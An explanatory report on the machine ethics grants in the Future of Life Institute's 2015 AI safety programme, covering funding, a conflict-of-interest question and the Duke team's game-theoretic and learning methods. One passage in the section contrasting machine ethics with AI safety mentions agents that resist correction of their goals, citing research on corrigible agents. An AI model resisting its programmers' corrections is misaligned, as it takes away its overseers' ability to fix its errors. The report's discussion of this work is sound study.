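# Machine ethics projects in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grants

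## The 2015 grant competition and its machine ethics projects

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit based in Boston, ran one of the earliest programmes to fund AI safety, a grant competition for research on keeping artificial intelligence "robust and beneficial". FLI chose 37 teams. Most proposed technical work in computer science, but a few planned to study how machines could make moral decisions or learn what people value. In one machine ethics project, Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke University proposed to build considerations such as rights and promises into AI systems, and FLI recommended $200,000 for the work. In another, Francesca Rossi, then a professor at the University of Padova, proposed to put ethical principles into decisions that people and machines make together, and FLI recommended $275,000.

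### Machine ethics and AI safety

Machine ethics is research on building moral judgment or moral limits into the decisions of machines. In 2015 researchers in the field usually took their examples from machines that existed or seemed close, such as self-driving cars and companion robots, and asked what such a machine ought to do when its options differ morally. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems, including very capable ones, from causing serious unintended harm. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that helped pay for the competition, was concerned in 2015 about systems that might match human performance at a wide range of cognitive tasks some time this century. Such systems could bring great benefits, but could also cause catastrophic accidents or help people who meant harm.

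Researchers in machine ethics and AI safety could see different problems in the same robot. Suppose a care robot has promised one patient to stay at the bedside and then hears another patient fall. In machine ethics, the problem is how much a promise weighs against an injury, and whose view should count. The designers can more or less assume that the robot will carry out whatever answer they give it. AI safety researchers can't take that for granted, at least with very capable systems. Another of the 37 grants, described in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, went to Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent might resist correction whichever goals are morally right, and part of Fallenstein's plan was to improve toy models of a "corrigible" agent, meaning one that avoids the incentive to resist when its programmers try to fix errors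 in its goals.

The fields overlap in AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what people intend or value. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish machine ethics from alignment by method. They say that machine ethics researchers embed explicit moral reasoning in a machine, whereas alignment researchers aim for acceptable behaviour more indirectly, typically by training on human preferences without representing morality explicitly. They add that the boundary is not always sharp. The distinction fits the 2015 projects only loosely, since Conitzer's team planned from the start to use machine learning to find out which factors sway people's moral judgments.

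In a top-down approach to machine ethics, designers give a machine explicit moral principles to apply. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns moral behaviour from examples, judgments or experience. Explicit principles can come from several moral theories. Under deontological ethics, an act is right if it conforms to duties and respects rights, even when violating them would do more good. Under consequentialist ethics, only the results of an act make it right or wrong. Under virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do. The Duke team complained that most existing AI systems were consequentialist by default, because they based their decisions on consequences alone. The Duke and Padova proposals both used a hybrid design, which combines stated principles with learning.

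### From Puerto Rico to 37 grants

The competition grew out of a conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the press out and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's statements without permission. The programme covered both near-term and long-term concerns. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reported that its director Nick Bostrom spoke on the safety of superintelligence and Mike Osborne on automation and employment.

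*Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2015, lists three main results of the meeting. One was an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI, which more than 8,600 people signed. Another was a document of research priorities, which became the basis of the grant programme. The third was a $10 million donation to the institute for a global research programme, which Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made on 15 January. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

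FLI released its call for proposals on 22 January and offered about $6 million in this first wave. It invited applications for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, lasting up to three years, and for larger grants to found research centres on AI policy. Applicants for project grants had until 1 March to send a summary of 300 to 500 words with a draft budget and a curriculum vitae. A panel screened these and invited the stronger applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel ranked them. FLI announced the winners on 1 July. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives 1 September as the start date and 31 August 2018 as the end date for multi-year grants.

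In its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted nearly 300 applicants for the 37 awards. In its annual report, it put the number at "over 300" and the total they requested at $105 million. Open Philanthropy reviewed the early applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones unfunded. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million more, and at the panel's meeting in late June it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged to be among the strongest. This money also loosened a restriction on Musk's gift, which FLI had to spend in equal parts over three years and so could not use up on one-year and two-year projects. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line before it contributed. It did not name them, so outsiders cannot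 tell whether either of the central machine ethics projects depended on its contribution.

FLI has published several totals for the round. Its July 2015 announcement gave about $7 million, and its annual report gave $7.1 million, close to the sum of Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1.186 million. The individual grants listed in the annual report add up to only $6,704,830, and FLI's current page for the programme gives $6.5 million. The renewal rules may account for part of the difference, though FLI has not said so. FLI paid multi-year grants one year at a time, and its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) warned applicants that a committee would probably cut or end some of them after reading the yearly progress reports. All amounts below are the sums FLI recommended in 2015, which are not necessarily what each team spent.

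### How machine ethics qualified

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) lists machine ethics under the heading "Law and ethics", alongside liability for autonomous systems, a possible ban on some autonomous weapons, and privacy. FLI gave the example of a self-driving car, asking how it should weigh a small probability of injuring a person against the near-certainty of a large material cost, and whether national standards should govern such choices. FLI expected, "very roughly", to spend half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on education, and 15% on law, ethics and economics together. Machine ethics was only one of the topics sharing that last 15%. However, applicants did not have to stay within that category, and a project to write algorithms for moral decisions could equally count as computer science.

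FLI gave priority to research that would help keep AI robust and beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", so a project's subject alone did not determine whether it won. An applicant could meet this test by working directly on advanced future AI, or by working on a near-term problem whose solution would probably be an important first step toward solving a long-term one. Research on self-driving cars plainly had to qualify in the second way. A rule for weighing injury against property damage is useful on the road today, but an applicant would have to argue that it also bears on machines far more capable than their makers.

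The summaries published by the Future of Life Institute differ in how far they make that argument. In *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer's team hopes that its work will eventually lead to highly advanced AI systems that act ethically and are more robust and beneficial as a result. The summary doesn't explain how plausible moral judgments now would lead to ethical conduct by much stronger systems. Rossi's summary, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, discusses only driving, assistive technology and health care, and argues that people would trust and more readily accept machines that behave as ethically as other people do. It also promises to bound the risk that an agent breaks its ethical rules under uncertainty, which is a safety aim for both present and future systems. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington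 used language closer to that of AI safety. His summary, *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning* (2023), starts from the danger that a system pursuing its goal will cause harmful side effects, and treats ethics as a set of social norms that the system must not knowingly violate.

FLI told applicants that it would not fund "fishing for money", by which it meant recasting an existing research programme to suit the theme of the call. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they could not tell which kinds of research were eligible. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become somewhat more worried about proposals that were about safety only in name and funded work the researchers would have done anyway. It named no project, so the remark is not evidence against the machine ethics grants in particular. But a sceptic would raise the same doubt about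 them, since game theory, voting and preference modelling were established subjects before 2015.

### The projects with moral content

The table below lists the seven grants, out of 37, whose project title or published summary names ethics, moral judgment or human values as something machines are meant to follow, learn or be sensitive to. The titles and amounts come from FLI's annual report and grant pages.

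| Investigator | Amount | Title | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | $342,727 | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | Have AI systems learn what humans value |
| Francesca Rossi, University of Padova | $275,000 | Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems | Put ethical principles and safety limits into joint decisions by people and machines |
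| Owain Evans, University of Oxford | $227,212 | Inferring Human Values: Learning "Ought", not "Is" | Infer people's preferences from their choices, allowing for human error and impulse |
| Vincent Conitzer, Duke University | $200,000 | How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence | Add rights, roles, promises and motives to systems that weigh only consequences |
| Daniel Weld, University of Washington | $200,000 | Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning | Have planning algorithms avoid harmful side effects and keep to social norms |
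| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines | Hold three workshops at the Hastings Center for experts from separate fields |
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | $20,000 | Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning | Teach machines human values through concepts learned as people learn them |

The seven projects received $1,444,939, or about 22% of the grant money in FLI's list. The two central projects account for $475,000 of that, or about 7% of the list's total. Most of the seven use computer science methods, so the 22% share does not mean that FLI exceeded its 15% for law, ethics and economics.

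A few exclusions are debatable. Michael Wooldridge's "Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research" ($125,000) has ethics in its title, but the code would apply to researchers, not machines. Peter Asaro's project dealt with legal liability for what autonomous agents do, and Heather Roff's with human control over weapons. Paul Christiano wanted a system to act as its human operator would have wanted if the operator had been involved. Open Philanthropy grouped his project with Russell's and Evans's as work on learning human values, but Christiano's own summary is about oversight and uses no moral terms. Bas Steunebrink's project on keeping self-improving machines "benevolent" is the hardest to classify. It was about whether a machine would keep respecting constraints as it changed itself, and it took the content of those constraints as given.

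### Rossi's advisory seat and the review

Rossi was an adviser to the organisation that funded her. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reproduced FLI's press release of 15 January, which listed Rossi and Stuart Russell as members of FLI's scientific advisory board. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, welcomed her to the board in the same issue that announced when grant applications would open. She was also president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence at the time, so FLI had reasons unrelated to the competition to want her advice.

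She was not the only adviser among the winners. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* listed Bostrom and Musk, the main donor, as members of the board. Russell and Rossi won the two largest project grants, and Bostrom won the only centre grant, worth $1.5 million. Together, the three grants make up nearly a third of the money in FLI's list.

Public information about the review neither confirms nor dispels the suspicion that this invites. FLI counted 16 reviewers and kept the outside ones anonymous, which is standard practice. It described the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors with some people from industry, and did not mention moral philosophy. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the panel and argued for 11 proposals to go forward. Ten did, and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy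 reported that some applicants were worried about the panel's composition but did not say what worried them. Neither the call nor the F.A.Q. contains a rule on applications from members of FLI's advisory board. The second funder was more open. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) ends with a list of friendships, former jobs and shared houses that connected its staff with applicants and with the people running the competition.

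None of this shows that Rossi judged her own proposal or influenced the decision on it. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the final meeting and thought the panel had consistently decided on quality, though Open Philanthropy was a co-funder and so not a neutral observer. Rossi's seat does show that she had a connection with an organisation concerned about advanced AI before the grant began, so the grant cannot have been her first contact with the field.

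### Signs of a lasting connection with AI safety

A grant from this programme shows that a panel in 2015 thought a project relevant, but not whether the researchers went on to work with people in AI safety after the money ended. Their intentions are hard to check, but four kinds of link, called safety ties here, leave a public record. A funding tie is later money from a donor or programme that supports AI safety as such. An institutional or co-author tie is a post at an organisation that works on AI safety, or a publication with people who work on it. A venue tie is a paper or talk at a conference or workshop devoted to AI safety. Public positions include signed letters, advisory seats and published arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

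Some of these ties are stronger evidence than others. Signing a letter takes a few minutes, while a new post or a series of joint papers takes years. Researchers can form any of these ties without changing their research. They also started from different positions. Rossi already had an advisory seat in January 2015, so an advisory seat in a later year would add little evidence.

A grant output is a work that FLI lists under the grant or that acknowledges the grant. Follow-on work is later work by the same people on the same line of research, funded by others or with no stated link to the grant. A paper that thanks FLI is evidence of what the $200,000 or the $275,000 funded. To avoid counting the grant twice, evidence that the researchers stayed in AI safety has to come from elsewhere.

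## The first Duke method: adding moral reasons to game theory

AI researchers who use decision theory and game theory can apply their results in many fields. A better algorithm for planning under uncertainty, for example, improves every application that relies on such planning. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues noted that moral decision making has no general theory of this kind. They asked whether engineers would therefore have to write ad hoc rules for each application, such as one set for a car about to crash and another for a program that matches kidney donors with patients. They proposed two ways to avoid this. Researchers could extend game theory so that its solutions account for moral reasons, or train a program on people's moral judgments.

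The paper is a grant output, since its acknowledgments list partial support from FLI. It appeared in a "Blue Sky" track for new ideas at the 2017 AAAI conference, a large AI meeting, and contains proposals rather than experiments or proofs.

The Duke team illustrated its objection to purely consequentialist AI with an example from medicine. Most people think it immoral to take a healthy patient's organs to save two or even five others, although more people would survive. Philosophers and psychologists explain such judgments by the difference between doing harm and allowing it, by intentions, by general rules such as "Don't kill", and by rights and roles. A programmer needs more than a list of these factors, so Conitzer and colleagues wanted a theory, presumably a quantitative one, that specifies which actions are right or wrong in a wide range of situations. Game theory already had a precise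 language for situations in which one person's choice affects another.

### The trust game and backward induction

Game theorists often draw a situation as a tree, called the extensive form of the game. At each branching point it is one player's turn, and each branch is an action that player can take. The leaves, where the game ends, give a payoff for every player. The tree also shows what the players know when they move. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, everyone can see the current state of play, whereas poker players cannot see one another's cards.

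To predict play from a game tree, game theorists need a solution concept, a rule for deciding which choices count as the outcome of the game. The standard ones assume that each player pursues only her own payoff. In a game of perfect information, the usual method is backward induction. The analyst starts with the last decision, finds the action with the highest payoff for the player making it, and then moves back to the previous decision, taking the later choice as given. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing her own plan at any point in the tree, even one the players never reach.

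The trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe studied in 1995, is a standard case in which people depart from this prediction. In a simplified version, player 1 holds $100. If she keeps it, the game ends with $100 for her and nothing for player 2. If she hands it over, the experimenter triples it, and player 2 can either keep all $300 or return $150. Player 2 moves last, so the analysis starts with him. He prefers $300 to $150, so he keeps everything. Player 1 foresees this, so she keeps her $100. The players end up with $100 between them, although they could have had $150 each.

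In experiments, people generally do hand over money, and those who receive it generally give some back. Conitzer and colleagues thought it likely that many people feel it is wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has trusted him, and that player 1 expects him to act accordingly. Researchers who study how people play often point out that humans cannot do a complete game-theoretic analysis in their heads, but Conitzer and colleagues doubted that this was the main reason here, because the trust game is so simple.

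The payoffs show how much money each player ends up with but not how the players got there. When people judge an act, they look at the past as well as the future. An act may be ungrateful because it harms someone who helped earlier, or untrustworthy because it breaks a promise. Suppose player 2 promises at the start to return half. A modeller can add the promise to the tree as an extra move, but if it changes no payoffs, player 2 still keeps the $300 under backward induction.

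In January 2017 slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues illustrated the problem with two drivers. If the first driver waits, she gets a payoff of 3 and the second driver gets 0. If she moves aside, the second driver can either pass, which gives the first driver 4 and the second 1, or steal her parking spot, which gives the first driver 0 and the second 3. A selfish second driver would steal the spot, so the first driver stays put and both do worse than they could have. The example involves no promise or gift of money, so if stealing the spot is a betrayal, the reason must be that the first driver made herself vulnerable by moving aside.

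### Can the payoffs carry the moral reasons?

A defender of standard game theory can reply that payoffs can represent everything a player cares about, including other people's welfare, and not just money. Conitzer and colleagues accepted this for altruism. Suppose player 2 values each dollar that player 1 receives at *a* times a dollar of his own. Keeping everything is then worth 300 to him, and returning half is worth 150 + 150*a*. He returns the money only if *a* is greater than 1, which means valuing a stranger's dollar more than his own. A dislike of unequal outcomes is a more plausible motive, since it could lead him to prefer $150 each without such extreme generosity.

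Neither motive involves a debt, however. In the dictator game, as Collins describes it in *Sequential games*, one player receives a sum of money and may give some of it away, while the other has no choice to make. If an experimenter gives player 2 the $300 and lets him keep it or pass $150 to player 1, the possible outcomes are the same as those that follow player 1's gift in the trust game. A player 2 who cares only about outcomes must therefore choose the same way in both games. But player 1 puts her own money at risk only in the trust game, and many people would say that player 2 owes her more because of it.

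Conitzer and colleagues concluded that an analyst has to assess the players' moral obligations while solving the game, rather than deciding beforehand how much the players care about each other and writing this into the payoffs at the leaves of the game tree. They described betrayal as a case in which one person knowingly enables another to benefit them both, and the second person instead benefits even more while significantly hurting the first. Whether player 2 ought to look after player 1's interests therefore depends on what player 1 did and on the alternatives.

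For any single game, this conclusion looks too strong. Only one path leads to each leaf of a tree, so the leaf where player 2 keeps the $300 already identifies the betrayal. A modeller can subtract 200 from his payoff there to represent guilt. Player 2 then compares 100 with 150 and returns the money, so ordinary backward induction gives the moral answer. But the modeller had to decide beforehand that keeping the money was a betrayal and how bad it was. Each new game would need another such decision, which brings back the ad hoc rules the authors wanted to avoid.

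The right guilt penalty at a leaf can also depend on other branches of the tree. Suppose player 1's $100 will become worthless unless she hands it over. The two outcomes after the gift are the same as before, but she now gives up nothing by trusting player 2, and it is much less clear that he betrays her by keeping the money. His guilt should shrink, even though the only change is on the branch where she doesn't hand over the money. A modeller who puts fixed penalties on the leaves has to notice this and adjust them by hand, while a general method would have to work out the adjustment from the tree.

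In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer had considered a similar question about games in which one player commits to a strategy before the other moves. Applying one solution concept to a game is sometimes equivalent to applying another to a modified version of the game, and he asked whether the first concept then deserves separate study. He thought the answer probably depended on the case, and he defended separate study for commitment. An ethical solution concept can be defended in the same way. Even if changing the payoffs could reproduce its results, the concept would still be useful as a general rule for how to change them.

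The Duke team was not the first to look for such a rule. In 1993 the economist Matthew Rabin published a model of fairness in which players respond to how kindly others treat them, so what a player wants depends on beliefs about the other player as well as on the outcome. Conitzer therefore goes too far when he says, as quoted by Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, that game theory can easily handle pure altruism but that the literature is missing cases where "maybe you feel like you owe me something based on previous actions".

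People also appear to treat betrayal as a distinct kind of loss. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* describes work by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser on "betrayal aversion", a reluctance to depend on another person that differs from the ordinary dislike of risk. This work supports the view that money payoffs omit something important, but it concerns player 1's fear of betrayal, so it does not establish what player 2 ought to do.

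### Solving the game more than once

Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008), in *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*, had already proposed a way to combine moral assessment with solving a game. In Conitzer and colleagues' later summary, the analyst solves the game, changes the players' preferences based on the solution, solves the game again, and repeats these steps. After the change, player 2 wants player 1 to receive at least what she could have received in the previous solution, unless that would leave him with less than he would have received in it.

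In the simplified trust game, the first solution gives player 1 $100 and player 2 nothing, so player 2 now wants player 1 to end up with at least $100, as long as he does not lose money himself. Once he holds the $300, he can achieve this only by returning $150. Player 1 foresees this and hands over her money, and each ends up with $150. If her $100 would have become worthless anyway, the first solution gives her nothing, and player 2 can keep the $300 and still satisfy his new aim. His aim thus depends on what player 1 would have had if she had kept her money, and no one has to set a guilt penalty by hand.

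A larger version of the game, also drawn by Conitzer and colleagues, shows more clearly why the steps are repeated. In this version, player 1 can hand over $0, $50 or $100, and player 2 can return only multiples of $100. They did not complete the calculation, so the table applies the rule as they described it and assumes that player 2 keeps as much as he can once he has met his aim. Each pair of amounts lists player 1's money first.

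| Solution | Player 2's aim | Result of a $50 gift | Result of a $100 gift | Player 1's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Keep as much as possible | $50, $150 | $0, $300 | Give nothing: $100, $0 |
| Second | At least $100 for player 1 and $0 for himself | $150, $50 | $100, $200 | Give $50: $150, $50 |
| Third | At least $150 for player 1 and $50 for himself | $150, $50 | $200, $100 | Give $100: $200, $100 |

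Solving the game a fourth time gives the same outcome. Before that, each solution is better for both players than the last and becomes the new standard for judging betrayal. However, player 1 now finishes with twice as much as player 2, whereas they finished equal in the simplified game. The difference comes from which sums player 2 can return, not from any principle of fairness. On this reading, the rule protects a person from losing by trusting but does little to settle how the two should divide the gains.

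If player 2 can return any amount, he can meet his aim by giving back exactly what player 1 gave him. If she hands over $100, she gets $100 back and he keeps $200, so she is indifferent between trusting him and keeping her money. Megiddo (2023) argues in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* that a player in this position could break the tie by considering the other player's utility. Player 1 would then have a reason to hand over the money, since player 2 gains and she loses nothing. Breaking ties would not be enough without the ethical rule, because a selfish player 2 prefers $300 to $150.

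Letchford and colleagues defined the concept only for two players with perfect information. With three players, the analyst would have to decide whose earlier payoff to protect when two players' claims conflict. With imperfect information, player 2 might not know what player 1 had given up, or whether she had meant to trust him. Conitzer and colleagues named both extensions as topics for research. The rule also fails to account for promises that change no payoffs. If player 2 makes such a promise, the first solution stays the same, so he owes the same as he would have without it.

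### What a game tree leaves out

Other moral differences are not represented in the game tree, so they cannot affect the result of any solution concept. Conitzer and colleagues gave the example of a runaway train that will kill player 2 unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill player 3. In their slides, the three players receive 0, −100 and 0 if player 1 does nothing, and 0, 0 and −100 if she diverts the train. Swapping the names of players 2 and 3 turns one branch into the other. Many people think it wrong to divert the train, because player 1 would then be killing someone instead of letting someone die. The tree does not capture this distinction, because the words "do nothing" are not formally part of the game, though they may appear on the drawing.

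The Duke researchers proposed marking one action at every decision point as "passive", so that a solution concept could treat harm that a player causes differently from harm that she allows. This is a small change to the notation, but it leaves two hard questions open. The first is which action is passive. For a car already moving towards a child, it is not obvious whether driving on counts as doing nothing. The second is how much the difference between causing and allowing harm matters. A theory might permit player 1 to divert the train to save five people but not to save one, and the analyst would need a further rule for that.

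Roles raise a similar problem. In the slides, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues contrasted saving one's own patient with saving someone else's. If both patients would lose the same amount, the payoffs do not reflect the special duty a doctor may have to one of them. The slides list roles and relationships as open questions but propose no notation for them. The paper also does not suggest how to represent rights or a rule such as "Don't kill", although its authors had named both as reasons to go beyond consequences. If a modeller gives each death a payoff of −100 and adds up the losses, killing one patient to save five still gives the better total. A strict rule against killing would exclude that action however many people it saved.

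Accounting for what people deserve sometimes requires changing the game tree. A solution concept can in principle reflect what player 2 deserves for an earlier move in the same game, but if he deserves less because of a crime he committed before the game began, the modeller has to add the crime to the tree.

The last gap concerns wording. People can respond differently to two descriptions of the same dilemma, or to the same dilemmas in a different order. Conitzer and colleagues thought the right way to handle these effects depends on the system's purpose. A system meant to predict human moral judgments would have to reproduce them, but one meant to make coherent judgments might have to avoid them. A game tree suits the second purpose better because it omits the wording.

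### The concept reported in 2016

On 30 September 2016, about a year into the grant, FLI published Kumar's page with a progress report on the Duke project. According to the report, the team was defining new solution concepts that specify what it means to act ethically. It had defined one and outlined an axiomatic proof to justify it, which would show that the concept follows from conditions that an acceptable solution ought to satisfy. The team had also designed a heuristic algorithm, which aims to find solutions quickly but isn't guaranteed to succeed. The report says that the algorithm "appears to be highly effective" but gives no test results.

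The team also planned experiments on variants of the trust game and intended to use the results to refine its concepts. It had begun building online interfaces that would let people in different places play at the same time. Such experiments could have tested the weak points of the 2008 rule. If player 2 can return any sum, the rule requires him only to repay what player 1 gave, whereas a concern for equality would lead him to share the gains. The team could also have compared games with and without a promise.

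The team does not appear to have published any of this. The 2017 paper and the slides mention only the 2008 concept. Conitzer's publication list, which runs to mid-2022, includes the 2008 paper but no later one whose title refers to an ethical solution concept or a trust game experiment. He and Yuan Deng, a co-author of the 2017 paper, published two papers on "disarmament games" in 2017 and 2018, but the slides present that work as a separate topic. The list does include a 2018 paper on when people accept decisions by computers, the subject of a survey also described in the progress report. The concept in the progress report may have been published after mid-2022 or under a title that does not reveal it. It may also have been a development of the 2008 concept rather than an entirely new one.

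The publication record therefore contains no evidence that the grant produced a finished ethical solution concept. The 2008 concept was not a grant output, since it came seven years before the competition. It was not a central line of research in the years between, either. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford 2013), a dissertation that Conitzer supervised, has chapters on commitment and security problems but none on the ethical concept.

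By August 2017 Conitzer was putting more emphasis on human judgments. In the abstract for a conference talk, *Moral Artificial Intelligence and the Societal Tradeoffs Problem*, he said he would discuss both methods briefly, then turned to how to combine the judgments of people who disagree. He later returned to game theory with Caspar Oesterheld in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, an agenda for achieving cooperation between advanced AI agents. Other researchers continued to bring moral ideas into game theory. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yew (2021) developed a formal logic for stating when a player faces an ethical dilemma, and proved that their axioms capture the properties of such dilemmas in games of perfect information.

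## The second Duke method: learning moral judgments from people's answers

The Duke team's alternative to an ethical solution concept was to train a program on people's moral judgments. Researchers ask people about particular cases and use a learning algorithm to look for a pattern in the answers, so they don't have to decide in advance how much a promise or a right counts. In an interview that Kumar quoted in 2016, Conitzer described the aim as predicting what people decide in ethically difficult situations. If a program became very good at this, he said, it could make those decisions itself.

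### From labelled cases to predictions

Conitzer and colleagues set out the procedure in the other half of their 2017 paper. Researchers describe each case by its features, meaning the facts that may matter morally. For a car about to crash, these might include the expected number of deaths under each option and who was at fault. The researchers then ask people to judge the cases and label each case with the verdicts. A learning algorithm searches the labelled cases for a rule that links features to verdicts, and the trained model predicts the verdict in a new case from its features. In 2017 someone had to supply the features by hand because programs, unlike recent language models, could not work well enough from a description in ordinary English.

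In slides for a talk on the paper, Conitzer and colleagues illustrated the learning step with eight labelled cases. Each has six yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no verdict. The drawing labels three of the features, apparently whether a person has an address, a criminal record and an income. It doesn't show what is being decided, but a loan application would fit. From these cases the algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a verdict. Anyone with a criminal record gets a no. Someone without a record gets a yes if she has no address, or if she has both an address and an income.

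The tree matches all eight verdicts. A simpler rule also matches them: anyone with an income and no criminal record gets a yes. The two give different answers for a person with no address, no record and no income, a combination that isn't among the eight cases. The tree gives her a yes, but would give her a no if she had an address. The drawing is only a teaching example, but a model trained on real moral judgments can also reproduce every answer people gave and still go wrong on a kind of case nobody asked them about. The slides list how to generalise as one of the concerns with this method.

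The choice of features is also partly a moral choice. In a program that allocates kidneys, the urgency of a patient's need is an obvious feature. Conitzer and colleagues asked whether a patient's past large donation to medical research should also matter. For a general system, they wanted abstract features that apply in many domains, and they looked for them in psychology and philosophy. One candidate was the set of five "moral foundations" that the psychologists Haidt and Joseph had proposed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The team described its approach at a workshop as bottom-up, but a model with features like these starts from a theory of what matters morally.

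Conitzer and colleagues also wanted the model to be interpretable, since ethics often requires an agent to explain why an act was right, not just do it. They expected the two Duke methods to complement each other. The verdict of an ethical solution concept could serve as one feature in the learned model, and the model could reveal moral factors the solution concept had missed.

### Predicting ratings of everyday wrongs

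The team's first results, in the September 2016 progress report, came from an existing data set. Clifford and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong of the Duke team, had published a collection of short descriptions of wrongdoing in 2015. In one, a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during her talk. People rate each act from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 5 ("extremely wrong"). *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a later study that used the same collection, gives other examples, such as a boy who skips a queue because his friend works there and a morgue employee who eats pizza off a dead body.

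The Duke team predicted the ratings with recommender systems, the kind of program that suggests films. Such a program predicts a person's rating of one item from her ratings of other items and from the ratings of people with similar tastes. If people who condemn the stapler throwing as strongly as she does also tend to condemn queue-jumping, the program predicts that she will too. The researchers don't need to name any moral features in advance, because the algorithm can generate its own from patterns in the ratings. This suited the team's hope of discovering new principles behind people's judgments. In its usual form, however, a recommender system needs some ratings of an act before it can predict others. It fills gaps in a table of known people and acts, which is easier than judging a new case.

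The best algorithm predicted the exact rating 55% of the time. The team compared this with 20%, the success rate of random guessing among five answers. Random guessing is a weak baseline because people don't use the five answers equally often. If half of all ratings were 4, a program that always answered 4 would be right 50% of the time. Predicting the most common rating for each act would be a still better baseline, since most people presumably think the morgue employee did something worse than the boy in the queue. The progress report doesn't give the accuracy of either baseline, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement over 20% came from the recommender system.

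A count of exact matches also does not show the size of the errors. Predicting 4 for someone who answers 5 counts as a failure, just as predicting 1 does. The highest achievable score may be well below 100%, because people do not always give the same answer twice. The 55% could therefore come from a good model or a poor one.

Even a good score on this task would leave much of the original problem unsolved, because each description contains one act and no alternatives, while a car about to crash has to choose between options that may all be bad. The team said it would try other algorithms in the following months, but the 2017 paper does not mention the 55% result or any later figure.

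### Whether people want a computer to decide

The progress report also described surveys on whether people want a computer to make morally weighty decisions at all. The team suggested that an AI agent able to predict these preferences could use them to decide whether to make a given decision itself. In the early data, people's preferences depended mainly on how capable they thought computers and humans were, rather than on concerns about fairness or harm.

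Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues published the completed work in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (2018) and thanked FLI for funding it. Across three online surveys, they gave 296 people 18 scenarios, including one about sentencing convicted defendants and one about how far a vehicle stays behind the one ahead. Participants marked on a seven-point scale whether humans or computers should decide. Those who thought computers were good at complicated tasks were more willing to let them decide. People also tended to prefer computers for decisions they had already heard of computers making. Age made no difference, and neither did telling participants that a human could override the computer.

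The result about fairness and harm is narrow because Kramer and colleagues measured moral concerns with general questionnaires, for instance on which moral values a person usually relies on. Some of these scores correlated with preferences in one survey but not in the next. The paper describes no question about whether a computer would sentence defendants fairly, so participants may have cared about fairness in ways the surveys did not detect. But Chicago Booth's *What Would Make Americans Eat Better?* describes experiments by Dietvorst and Bartels in which people did object to algorithms when a decision seemed morally relevant. In one, 700 participants considered a health insurer that might let an algorithm make choices about customers' plans.

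Kramer and colleagues then tested whether they could change people's preferences. They had 177 people read an article about kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. On average, readers moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. Two versions of the article had the strongest effect. The simplest said only that a computer could direct an exchange, and the fullest added that computers already did so in some places and were believed to do it better. Versions that added only one of these facts had a weaker effect.

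The researchers suspected that people told one fact noticed that the other was missing. They asked 154 more people to imagine learning that computers already coordinated exchanges. With no further information, participants moved 0.78 points towards computers. When the question added that there was not yet enough data to compare computers with humans, they moved 0.29 points towards humans. If one added sentence can reverse the direction of the shift, surveys of acceptance are a poor guide to whether a computer ought to make the decision.

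### Combining judgments that conflict

When many people judge the same cases, they will disagree, but a program that acts on their judgments must still choose one action. Conitzer and colleagues considered adopting the values of one person or group, letting models of different people vote, or using only the values that everyone shares. The last two options belong to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision.

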